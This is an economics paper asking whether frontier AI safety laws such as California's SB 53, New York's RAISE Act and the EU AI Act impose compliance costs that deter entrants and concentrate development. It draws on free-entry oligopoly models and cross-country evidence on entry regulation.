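# Do AI safety compliance costs deter entry and concentrate frontier development? Methods and evidence

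## What is claimed, and which rules it concerns

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models trained with at or near the most computing power anyone has used. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that place safety duties on the companies building them, and the White House has obtained voluntary commitments from six large firms. Most of the duties involve writing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publishing some facts about each new model, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Complying takes staff, lawyers and sometimes outside auditors. Critics say the expense will keep new firms out and leave frontier AI to the few companies already building it.

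The criticism concerns one side effect of the rules. Even if a rule made the industry more concentrated, it could still be worth having for the harm it prevents.

### Four links

Critics usually put the objection in a single sentence, but it contains four claims, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. A safety rule imposes a cost on developers.
2. The cost weighs more on entrants than on incumbents.
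3. Some would-be entrants therefore stay out, or some small developers leave.
4. Frontier development becomes more concentrated than it would have been without the rule.

The cost in the first link is compliance cost, which is what a firm spends or forgoes only because a rule requires it. Invoices and payrolls show a company's total spending on safety, which may be much larger than the part the rule caused. California's 2025 frontier AI law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. For those companies, the compliance cost is only the cost of whatever the law requires beyond the framework they would have published anyway. A newcomer that would have published nothing bears the full cost, so incumbents' voluntary practices weaken the first link for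 incumbents and strengthen the second.

Whether the second link holds depends largely on the kind of cost. A fixed cost does not grow with a firm's output, while a variable cost does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule requires every developer to keep a compliance team costing $2 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a firm that earns $100 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. A levy of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both. Some duties fall in between. A report on each new model costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, but a firm with more models must write more reports. Exemptions for small firms can also reverse the link, so that incumbents bear more of the burden. Testing the link therefore requires data on how much the rule, as written, costs firms of different sizes.

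A compliance cost that falls unevenly on firms may still not change any firm's decision, because a firm that expects to earn many times that cost will enter the market anyway. Entry means the arrival of a new competitor, whether a new firm or an existing firm from another field. Establishing the third link requires evidence about behaviour, namely how many firms entered and left the market compared with a similar market that the rule did not affect. This evidence is hard to collect because a firm that was never founded leaves no record, and because natural entry barriers, above all the price of computing power, keep firms out even where no rule exists.

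The last link is about concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 score

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If a fifth firm had entered and won 10% of the market, taking customers from the others in proportion to their size, the shares would have been 36, 27, 18, 9 and 10, and the index 2,530. If a rule keeps that firm out, the index stays at 3,000. Comparing the index before and after the rule would show no change, although the rule left the market more concentrated than it would otherwise have been. Had the entrant won only 2% of the market, the index would have been about 2,885, so a rule can deter several small firms without much effect on concentration.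 It is also unsettled whether to measure shares by revenue, users or computing power, which could each give a different ranking of the same AI companies.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

Most of the American laws enacted so far are of this type. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed a third law in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, though some duties start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He considers mandated transparency the right starting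 point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

The three laws use the same two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

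Most of the work falls on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside assessors, how they secure a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and how they handle risks from using the model internally. They must review the framework every year and regularly send the state summaries of the risks of internal use. According to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, neither California nor New York requires particular tests (*Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). A developer therefore determines much of its own compliance cost when it writes the framework, though it risks a penalty if it fails to follow it.

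Some duties in California's SB 53 apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and the same is true of the New York and Illinois measures. These laws are often described as covering only companies above the revenue line, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes SB 53 that way. The table follows the enacted California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended and, for most Illinois entries, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text.

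| Duty | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model | All three states | All three states |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
| California's whistleblower rules | No retaliation; notice of rights to safety staff | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
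| Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | All three states |
| Filing with the regulator and a share of its costs | No | New York |
| Annual outside audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |

The duties below the revenue line are light. The basic report consists of a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer can put all this in the model card, a description that companies commonly publish with a model anyway. A developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, so it presumably needs someone on hand to do this. The civil-penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that files late faces no fine under them. In California, an employee can still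 sue over retaliation.

The revenue threshold affects the two kinds of entrant differently. A start-up with no sales can train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only the duties in the middle column. A company that already earns billions in another field becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, because the law counts the whole group's revenue, but it is also the entrant best able to pay. The remaining case is a young developer that succeeds, which takes on all the heavier duties at once when its sales pass $500 million. The engrossed Illinois bill eases this slightly by giving a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins.

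New York also requires large frontier developers to jointly cover the operating costs of the state office that administers the act. They pay in pro rata shares, but the clause on shares does not specify the basis for dividing them, so the burden on each company is hard to judge. If shares were proportional to revenue, a company just over the threshold would pay the same fraction of its revenue as a much larger one, whereas equal shares would be a fixed cost and take a larger fraction from the smaller company.

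Developers cannot easily escape these laws by moving. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty (2026)). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, the laws would amount to a national rule in practice, and their effect would be harder to measure because few American developers would remain unaffected for comparison.

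### The European Union's AI Act

The European law, enacted in 2024, also covers models trained with less compute. Companies whose general-purpose models took at least 10^23 operations to train must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with at least 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk.

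A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to outside evaluation unless a similar model has already proved safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception may matter more to small developers than to large ones if specialists prefer better-known clients.

These tiers depend on compute and capability, and have no revenue threshold to separate start-ups from large companies. They also cover more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Those counts are based on Epoch's estimates of training runs, so they probably miss some models.

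Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) cites an Epoch projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold meant to cover only the leaders will come to cover firms well behind them, which are the firms from which new competitors would have to come. Lopes Maldonado calls the result of covering too many developers a "compliance tax". She is equally worried about covering too few, since a developer can derive a small but highly capable model from a larger one and stay under the threshold. The European Commission can change its thresholds itself, while California's technology department must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

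One alternative is to regulate large companies rather than particular models, as American law often does in finance and insurance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this approach on the ground that model-based criteria go out of date quickly. The $500 million threshold is already a partial step in that direction.

### Voluntary audits and prior approval

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord places no duty on non-signatories, but the White House is considering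 whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). If it does, entrants without such procedures might have to meet a standard that six large companies designed around their own.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would require assessment by an independent third party. It uses California's definition of a frontier model and would override state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks it is the best federal framework so far, but he judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override state laws so broadly (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The audit would add to a large developer's compliance costs, but replacing several state regimes with one could reduce them.

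A heavier kind of rule would bar a company from releasing a model, or from training the next one, until a regulator approved or a waiting period ended. Bills in Congress would do this in various forms, but none had become law by early December 2026. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a government review before release, but the order it issued in June only invited companies to take part. The rules that have passed so far are the lighter ones. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does.

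### The dispute

Those who expect the rules to entrench incumbents start from the second link. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and raises the worry that large firms can meet such requirements more easily than smaller rivals. On this view, the danger grows as requirements accumulate, with a framework this year, an audit in 2028, and perhaps an approval process after that. A company with billions in revenue can afford each of these.

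Defenders of the laws have two replies. The first is that the thresholds spare small firms. California's legislature included the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in SB 53. The law also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to the most expensive input, if the state funds it. This reply is strong for a company with a model under 10^26 operations, which has no obligations under the state laws, and fairly strong for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million. It is weaker in Europe, and it doesn't address the burden on a developer about to cross the $500 million threshold.

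The other reply is that computing costs far more than compliance. CSIS observes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and ability to raise money needed to keep working at the frontier. SB 1047 paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum of $100 million in computing cost, which gives some idea of what a new developer would spend before any compliance costs. A duty to publish a document seems unlikely to change the decision to enter when training costs that much. The argument does not extend to approval requirements and delays, because a developer that has borrowed to train a model pays interest for every month it cannot sell the model, and that interest rises with the cost of training.

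## How a compliance cost changes the number of firms

The same compliance cost may drive out a third of the firms in one market and hardly any in another. Economists explain the difference with models in which firms decide whether to enter, pay a fixed cost if they do, and then compete. The simplest uses Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. This is a crude model of an AI market, but most objections to it can be addressed by changing one assumption and recalculating.

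Suppose that all firms sell the same product, that an extra unit costs nothing to make, and that every entrant pays a fixed cost F. S is the size of the market, which one can think of as the number of customers. If total output is X, the price is

p = 1 − X/S.

A firm that sells one more unit gains the price but slightly lowers what it gets for the x units it already sells, at a cost of x/S. It expands until the gain equals the loss, so 1 − X/S = x/S. With N identical firms, X = Nx, each firm therefore produces S/(N + 1), and the price is 1/(N + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost:

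π(N) = S/(N + 1)².

Firms enter as long as this profit covers F. If N can be any number, not just a whole one, entry stops where the two are equal:

N = √(S/F) − 1.

This derivation follows *Static Models of Oligopoly*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business. If N is the number of firms and F is the fixed cost each firm pays, N + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, so a 1% rise in F lowers N + 1 by about 0.5%.

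The figure of 0.5% depends on how firms compete. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) reviews several alternatives. In one, firms sell different varieties to customers whose tastes are spread around a circle, and profit falls with the cube of the number of firms, so a 1% rise in F lowers N by only about a third of 1%. In another, customers choose partly at random, and the same rise lowers N − 1 by about 1%. Corchon and Fradera show that any observed combination of prices, profits and number of firms is compatible with the Cournot version, so it is also hard to test on market data alone.

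### The same rule in two markets

The fixed cost has a natural part K, which a firm would pay without regulation, and a regulatory part R, so F = K + R. For a frontier developer, K is mostly the cost of computing, staff and data. The table applies the same rule, with R = 0.01, to two markets of size S = 100. The units are arbitrary, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000/N because the firms have equal market shares.

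| | High natural barrier (K = 1) | Low natural barrier (K = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without the rule | 9 | 99 |
| Firms with the rule | 8.95 | 69.7 |
| Price without the rule | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Price with the rule | 0.1005 | 0.014 |
| Concentration index | 1,111 to 1,117 | 101 to 143 |

The rule adds 1% to the fixed cost in the first market and doubles it in the second. Its effect on N + 1 depends on the ratio of R to K. Fisman and Sarria Allende (2010), in *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization*, make the same distinction and expect the same result, and their comparison of industries across countries supports it.

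The second market loses nearly thirty firms, but the index stays very low. A rule may therefore deter the most entrants in the market where their absence affects concentration least.

Frontier AI looks more like the first market. Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute concentration among developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) largely to substantial fixed costs. *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), the published version of their paper, finds significant economies of scale and scope, but also fierce competition among the leaders. If a firm's other fixed costs are, say, $100 million, the $2 million compliance team from the earlier example raises F by 2% and lowers N + 1 by about 1%.

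Having fewer firms is not necessarily worse for society, because an entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms and ignores their loss when it decides to enter. With S = 1 and F = 1/64, *Static Models of Oligopoly* finds that seven firms enter although three would be best. This does not by itself justify compliance costs. Firms in the model break even, so customers receive all the net benefit, and they lose when a rule uses up resources and raises the price.

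### Whole firms, finance and delay

The number of firms must be whole, so the fractional drop to 8.95 in the table represents a small chance that the rule removes one firm. With S = 100, the market supports nine firms when the fixed cost is between 0.83, below which a tenth could break even, and 1, above which the ninth would make a loss. If the fixed cost is 0.9, each firm makes a profit of 0.1, and a rule that costs each firm 0.01 drives nobody out. If the fixed cost is 0.995, the same rule pushes the ninth firm into loss, and after it exits the remaining eight each make 0.23, up from 0.005 before the rule. If the fixed cost is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the rule removes a firm in about 6% of cases.

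Losing one firm does more damage when there are few firms. Going from nine firms to eight raises the price from 0.100 to 0.111. Going from three to two raises it from 0.25 to 0.33, and the concentration index from 3,333 to 5,000. But small groups of firms tend to be able to absorb a larger cost. The textbook section *Cournot Industry Performance* gives a formula for the most profit firms can earn without attracting another entrant. With S = 100, each of three firms can keep up to 2.25 of its gross profit of 6.25, while each of nine can keep only 0.17 of 1. So a small compliance cost is unlikely to drive out one of three firms, but the effect would be serious if it did.

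The formula also treats incumbents and entrants alike, as though every firm were deciding whether to enter. An incumbent has already spent much of K and cannot get it back, so it stays as long as its sales cover its running costs and R. An entrant must expect to cover K as well. A new rule is therefore more likely to deter entrants than to drive out incumbents, at least at first, so a count of exits would miss most of its effect.

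Entrants also need finance. The model assumes that any firm that expects to cover F can pay it, but a start-up has to raise the money before it has revenue. If investors will give it no more than 1.005 and K is 1, a rule costing 0.01 keeps it out even if the business would be very profitable. An incumbent can pay the same bill from its earnings. How often this happens depends on how many would-be entrants are that close to their funding limit, which the model does not cover.

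Delay can cost far more than paperwork. Suppose a developer has spent K = 1 on a model and must wait six months for approval. At 12% annual interest, the wait costs about 0.06, six times the paperwork cost in the example. Lost sales can cost even more. If a model sells for twelve months before a better one displaces it, and a waiting period takes up three of those months, the market is in effect a quarter smaller. With S = 75 and K = 1, the number of firms falls from 9 to 7.7. N + 1 falls by the same proportion whether K is high or low, so a high natural barrier does not soften the effect. The loss is smaller if the rule also delays the better model by three months, because the selling period is then still twelve months and the developer loses only the interest.

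### Costs that grow with output

Some duties, such as reviewing flagged conversations, may grow with use of the model. Suppose compliance costs t for each unit sold. The number of firms becomes

N = (1 − t)√(S/F) − 1.

If t = 0.01, N falls from 9 to 8.9 in the market with the high barrier and from 99 to 98 in the other. N + 1 falls by 1% in both, so comparing K with R doesn't help in judging this kind of duty. The price rises by exactly t, so customers pay the whole cost and the firms' margin over unit cost stays the same.

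*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes fixed costs from variable ones. In its analysis, a fixed cost that is the same for every option does not affect the choice among them unless it is large enough to change who takes part, while a variable cost affects that choice directly.

### When firms choose how much to spend

So far the natural cost K has been treated as fixed, but frontier developers choose how much to spend on training and research, and they spend more when a better model will win more customers. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, a term associated with John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Such costs weaken the usual expectation that a larger market will hold more firms, because a larger market also makes leadership worth more and so encourages every firm to spend more.

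Polo illustrates this with a model in which the price is fixed and firms compete through advertising. One can read the advertising as research spending. A firm's market share depends on its outlay relative to its rivals', and a number γ measures how strongly customers respond. When γ is between 1 and 2, the number of firms in an ever larger market approaches

γ/(γ − 1).

At γ = 1.5 the limit is three firms, however large the market becomes. An extra fixed cost then has almost no effect. With S = 100 and a margin of 1 on each sale, doubling F from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the number of firms from 2.998 to 2.996. The same doubling lowered the number by nearly thirty in the earlier market.

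In this model, a duty that costs every firm the same percentage of its research spending does not change the number of firms either. Every firm cuts its research enough to keep its total spending constant, so development slows but the firms' shares do not change. This result holds only if the percentage is the same for all firms, and would fail if a large developer could spread the cost of its tests over more research than a small one could.

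Some evidence from outside AI supports Sutton's account. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that minimum concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs and fell more slowly as those markets grew. The concentration may not hurt customers. In a simulation in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), quality rose faster than price as the market grew, even after the number of firms had begun to fall. The simulation used one set of parameter values, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

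### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analysed how a dominant firm can profit by raising the costs of a fringe of small competitors. One of its examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no period of losses. It can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises.

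The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost. That rise in price is

ΔMC / (1 + ε/[(1 − σ)εₛ]),

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and fringe producers respond to price. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the price rises by half of ΔMC. The strategy then pays if the dominant firm's average cost rises by less than half as much as its rivals' marginal cost.

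A fixed compliance cost does not change marginal cost, so it must affect competition through the number of rivals. For example, a market with S = 100 has one leader with no unit cost and fringe firms with a unit cost of 0.2. Every firm pays a fixed cost of 1. Fringe firms break even at a price of 0.30, and the market has room for four of them. The leader earns 9 before its fixed cost and 8 after it. If a rule adds 0.01 to every firm's fixed cost, the fringe's break-even price rises to 0.3005 and the number of fringe firms falls to 3.97. The leader's profit after fixed costs rises to 8.02, even though it also pays for compliance.

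The leader gains from a small common fixed cost whenever its margin is larger than that of the firms that just break even. Here its margin is three times theirs, so it gains twice what the rule costs it. But the gain is proportional to the cost, so the leader has little reason to lobby for a light rule.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) argue in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that even a firm with no such advantage can profit from a higher fixed cost if it drives a competitor out. With S = 100 and K = 7, the Cournot market has two equal firms, each earning a profit of 4.1. If one firm gets the fixed cost raised for both to just above 11.1, only one can survive, and it earns 13.9. But the rule must add about 59% to the fixed cost, and the firm behind it must be confident that its rival will be the one to leave. A light reporting duty would cost both firms money without forcing either out. Hviid and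 Olczak advise governments to be wary when firms seem to argue for rules against their own interests.

### Certification

Regulation can also help an entrant by giving buyers a reason to trust it. A hospital or bank may hesitate to use a model from an unknown developer because it cannot easily check the developer's claims. A credible certificate makes an established name less valuable. In the Cournot model, it enlarges the market for firms that qualify, and entry rises if certification increases S by a larger percentage than it increases F. A certificate costing 0.01 therefore raises entry if it increases demand by more than 1% in the market with K = 1, or by more than 100% in the market with K = 0.01.

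In 2009 eBay replaced its badge for good sellers with one that was harder to earn. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) compared 400 product categories, in which the share of sellers who lost the badge varied widely. Where the share of sellers with a badge fell by 10% more, entry rose by 3% more over the first three to six months. The effect on entry was no longer statistically significant after seven to twelve months, but entrants' average quality remained higher.

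A stricter badge can make entry more attractive to the best and worst sellers and less attractive to those in the middle. Suppose, in a simplified version of the study's model, that there are equal numbers of poor, medium and good sellers, whose goods are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a buyer. When medium and good sellers both qualify for the badge, buyers pay 2.5 to sellers with it and 1 to those without it. When only good sellers qualify, buyers pay 3 to sellers with the badge and 1.5 to those without it, since the unbadged group now includes the medium sellers. In line with this, the new entrants included more sellers of very high and very low quality. Incumbents that lost the badge received lower relative prices, and those that kept it gained market share.

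*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein and McManus, 2013) found that a badge on eBay's British site helped sellers most when they had short records, the category was crowded and few other sellers had one. The first condition favours entrants, but eBay required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 in sales over the previous year, so new sellers could not qualify immediately. A certificate for AI developers could likewise exclude entrants at first if it relied on a long safety record.

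A larger difference between eBay and most safety rules is that a seller could keep selling without a badge, while a developer that fails a mandatory requirement may have to withdraw its model. A framework that a company writes and publishes itself also gives buyers less assurance than an outside check. So if certification helps AI entrants at all, it is more likely to do so through audits than through the disclosure duties that make up most current law.

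### Exemptions below a size threshold

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms, as India's data protection law allows. In the example with one leader and four fringe firms, exempting the fringe lets all four stay in the market, because they still break even at a price of 0.30. The leader pays the compliance cost of 0.01, and its profit falls to 7.99 instead of rising to 8.02. If the leader alone faces a cost for each unit sold, it produces less, and small firms expand to fill the gap at the same price.

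This works only if the market has small firms. If it has none, an exemption can affect only firms that have not yet entered, and they will consider what they would owe if they grew. A start-up with a one in ten chance of passing the threshold should count a tenth of R when it decides whether to enter. That deters entry much less than the full R would, and the start-up would owe R at a time when it also had the revenue to pay it.

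A firm may also limit its output to stay below the threshold. If a fringe firm in the example would owe 0.01 on passing an output threshold, it would cut its output by up to 10% to avoid paying, even though the cost is only 1% of its gross profit. It would do this because profit falls little when output is slightly below its most profitable level. If many firms did the same, there would be bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold.

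For the other mechanisms, the effect of an exemption depends on how lawmakers write it:

- An entrant exempt from a waiting period could sell while the leader waited, which might be worth more than any saving on paperwork. Lawmakers may be reluctant to allow this, since a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue.
- Where firms compete by spending more on research, a computing threshold catches every firm that joins the race. A revenue threshold spares a well-funded start-up with few sales.
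- An incumbent that wants to raise rivals' costs would have reason to oppose the exemption, or to seek a threshold low enough to include its closest competitor.
- An exempt firm forgoes the benefit of certification unless it may apply voluntarily.

The table gives the predictions for a rule without an exemption. Margins are the difference between price and the cost of one more unit.

| Mechanism | Entry | Prices | Margins | Incumbents' profits |
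|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, high natural barrier | Slightly lower, with a small chance of losing a whole firm | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Equal firms lose the cost unless one of them leaves |
| Fixed cost, low natural barrier | Much lower | Higher | Higher | Near zero for equal firms; higher for firms with a cost advantage |
| Delay that shortens the selling period | Lower, whatever the natural barrier | Higher | Higher | Lower on their own delayed models, higher where rivals must wait |
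| Cost for each unit sold | Lower by a similar percentage in all markets | Higher by the amount of the cost | Unchanged | Roughly unchanged |
| Fixed cost where firms compete through research spending | Almost unchanged in a large market | Little change | Little change | Lower by the cost |
| Raising rivals' costs | Lower | Higher | Higher for the firm that gains | Higher for that firm |
| Certification that buyers trust | Higher if demand grows by a larger percentage than fixed cost | Higher for certified firms | Higher for certified newcomers | Lower where an established name was the main advantage |

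## Comparisons of entry across countries and industries

Nearly every country makes a new company register before it can trade, but the cost of registering varies enormously. Economists have used that variation to test the free-entry model's predictions that a higher cost of entry reduces the number of firms, and that the reduction is largest where other barriers to entry are low.

### Counting procedures

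*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) compares what the same hypothetical firm would have needed to do to set up in each of 85 countries in 1999. The firm was a domestically owned limited company in the largest city, with 5 to 50 employees, rented premises and no special industry requirements. The paper counts a procedure whenever the law made the founder deal with someone outside the firm, such as a registrar, a notary or a bank. A founder in France had to complete 15 procedures, including providing proof of a clean criminal record and publishing a notice in an approved journal. The paper measures time in official working days, assuming that founders took steps in parallel where they could. Its cost measure includes fees, forms, stamps and legal charges, but not bribes.

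The number of procedures ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic and averaged about 10. The average country required 47 working days and charges equal to 47% of annual income per person. The charges were less than 0.5% in the United States and more than 460% in the Dominican Republic. The average country had only 0.34 health and safety procedures and 0.14 environmental ones, so the figures mostly reflect the general burden of forming a company.

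Countries that required more procedures to start a business had more corruption and larger unofficial economies. Among countries with similar incomes, ten fewer procedures went with a corruption score 0.8 of a standard deviation better, roughly the difference between France and Italy. Heavier rules did not go with better products. Countries with more procedures had fewer certificates under ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management, and no less water pollution. If the rules protected incumbents, listed companies should have been more profitable where the rules were heavier, but Djankov and colleagues found no evidence of this, using profit figures they describe as very crude.

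These correlations cannot show that the procedures caused the corruption or the lower quality. The corruption may have come first, because officials who want bribes have a reason to invent procedures, and Djankov and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. A country with weak courts and a weak press might also have poor products and a government that regulates heavily because it lacks other remedies. The pattern persisted when they controlled for measures of the courts and the press, but countries differ in many other ways, including income. Business people rated competition as less intense in countries with more procedures, but controlling for income removed about two-thirds of that association, and the rest was not statistically significant.

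### Industries that are naturally easy to enter

Comparisons of entry rates face the same difficulty. Italy is known for its many small firms, yet *Entry Regulation as a Barrier to Entrepreneurship* (Klapper, Laeven and Rajan, 2004) found that corporations one or two years old made up only 3.8% of the Italian total in 1998–99, compared with an average of 13.5% in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The paper suggests that the cost of registration helps explain the difference. The table shows registration figures from Djankov and colleagues beside entry rates from Klapper and colleagues. These rates are averages across industries, so Italy's differs slightly from the 3.8% above.

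| Country | Procedures | Working days | Cost, % of income per person | New corporations, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 20 | 3.5 |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14 | 14.7 |
| Germany | 10 | 42 | 16 | 12.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 1 | 15.0 |
| Sweden | 6 | 13 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Greece | 15 | 36 | 59 | 15.4 |
| Hungary | 8 | 39 | 86 | 17.4 |

National entry totals reflect too many things to show the effect of registration alone. France had almost as many procedures as Italy but four times its entry rate. Registration was cheap in Sweden and very expensive in Greece, yet Greece had about twice as many new corporations for its size. Hungary's high rate is probably due in part to its recent move away from communism.

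Klapper and colleagues therefore compared industries within each country. If registration costs matter, they should reduce entry most in industries that new firms would otherwise find easy to enter. As a measure of natural ease of entry, they took each industry's entry rate in the United States, where registration costs almost nothing. Leaving out a control for the industry's size, their equation is

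E = a + b + φ × U × ln C,

where E is the share of new corporations in one industry in one country, U is the industry's entry rate in the United States, and C is the country's registration cost relative to income. The term a captures whatever makes the industry attractive in every country, and b whatever encourages or discourages entry throughout the country. If φ is negative, costly registration reduces entry more in the industries that are naturally easy to enter.

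With data on 21 European countries, they estimated φ at −0.175, with a standard error of 0.047, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The American entry rate was 7.19% in retail and 5.26% in paper manufacturing. Moving from the Czech Republic, where registration cost 8.2% of income per person, to Italy, where it cost 20.0%, would therefore narrow the gap between the two industries' entry rates by

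0.175 × (7.19 − 5.26) × ln(20.0/8.2) ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

Klapper and colleagues give 0.5 points for this example, but the coefficient and entry rates they report imply a different figure. Both figures are small compared with the average gap of about 5 points between the two industries.

Neither figure shows how much of Italy's shortfall of nearly ten points is due to registration costs. As Klapper and colleagues point out, their method "cannot tell us the overall magnitude of the effect", only how much larger it is in industries with naturally high entry. If costly registration lowered the entry rate by five points in every Italian industry, the term b would absorb the whole loss and φ would be zero. φ also does not show whether the cost reduced entry only in retail, or in both retail and paper but by more in retail.

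Within that limit, the result is fairly robust. It hardly changed when the estimates used only the differences in cost explained by countries' legal traditions, or when the sample included only small industries, which would have had little power to lobby for barriers. The effect was strongest in computer services and in post and telecommunications. It appeared in richer and less corrupt countries, where officials are more likely to enforce the rules, but not in poorer or more corrupt ones.

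Entrants to naturally high-entry industries were also larger where registration was costly. A one-standard-deviation increase in cost raised the average entrant's value added by €0.78 million in an industry one standard deviation higher in natural entry. This is a big difference, given that the median entrant's value added was €0.87 million. Part of it may reflect founders delaying registration, since they can trade without limited liability until the business is large enough to justify the fee.

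Incumbents also did less well. Growth in value added per worker in retail, relative to paper, was 0.7 percentage points lower in Italy than in the Czech Republic, when average growth was only about 1%. Klapper and colleagues attribute this to weak competition, which lets older firms grow lazy. The coefficient was −0.396 for firms more than five years old and −0.038 for firms aged three to five. But a test of whether the two differ gave a p-value of 0.30, so the evidence that older firms suffered more is weaker than the coefficients suggest.

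Ciccone and Papaioannou (2006), in *Red Tape and Delayed Entry*, also identify a risk in using the United States as a benchmark. The same industries may boom in America and in other lightly regulated countries simply because those economies are alike. Entry in those countries would then follow the American pattern more closely even if registration had no effect. Ciccone and Papaioannou therefore estimated, without using American data, how fast each industry would grow in a country facing average world conditions, and used the result to correct the American figures.

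They still found that slow registration held back entry in expanding manufacturing industries. In their basic estimates for 45 countries in the 1980s, increasing registration time from 24 days (Finland) to 62 days (Italy) cut annual growth in the number of establishments by about 0.4 percentage points more in a fast-growing industry than in a slow-growing one. Median growth was about 1%. Delay and the number of procedures gave more consistent results than fees. Fees as a share of income had no significant effect, although the logarithm of that share did. For AI, this is a reason to worry about waiting periods at least as much as the cost of paperwork.

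### The number and size of firms

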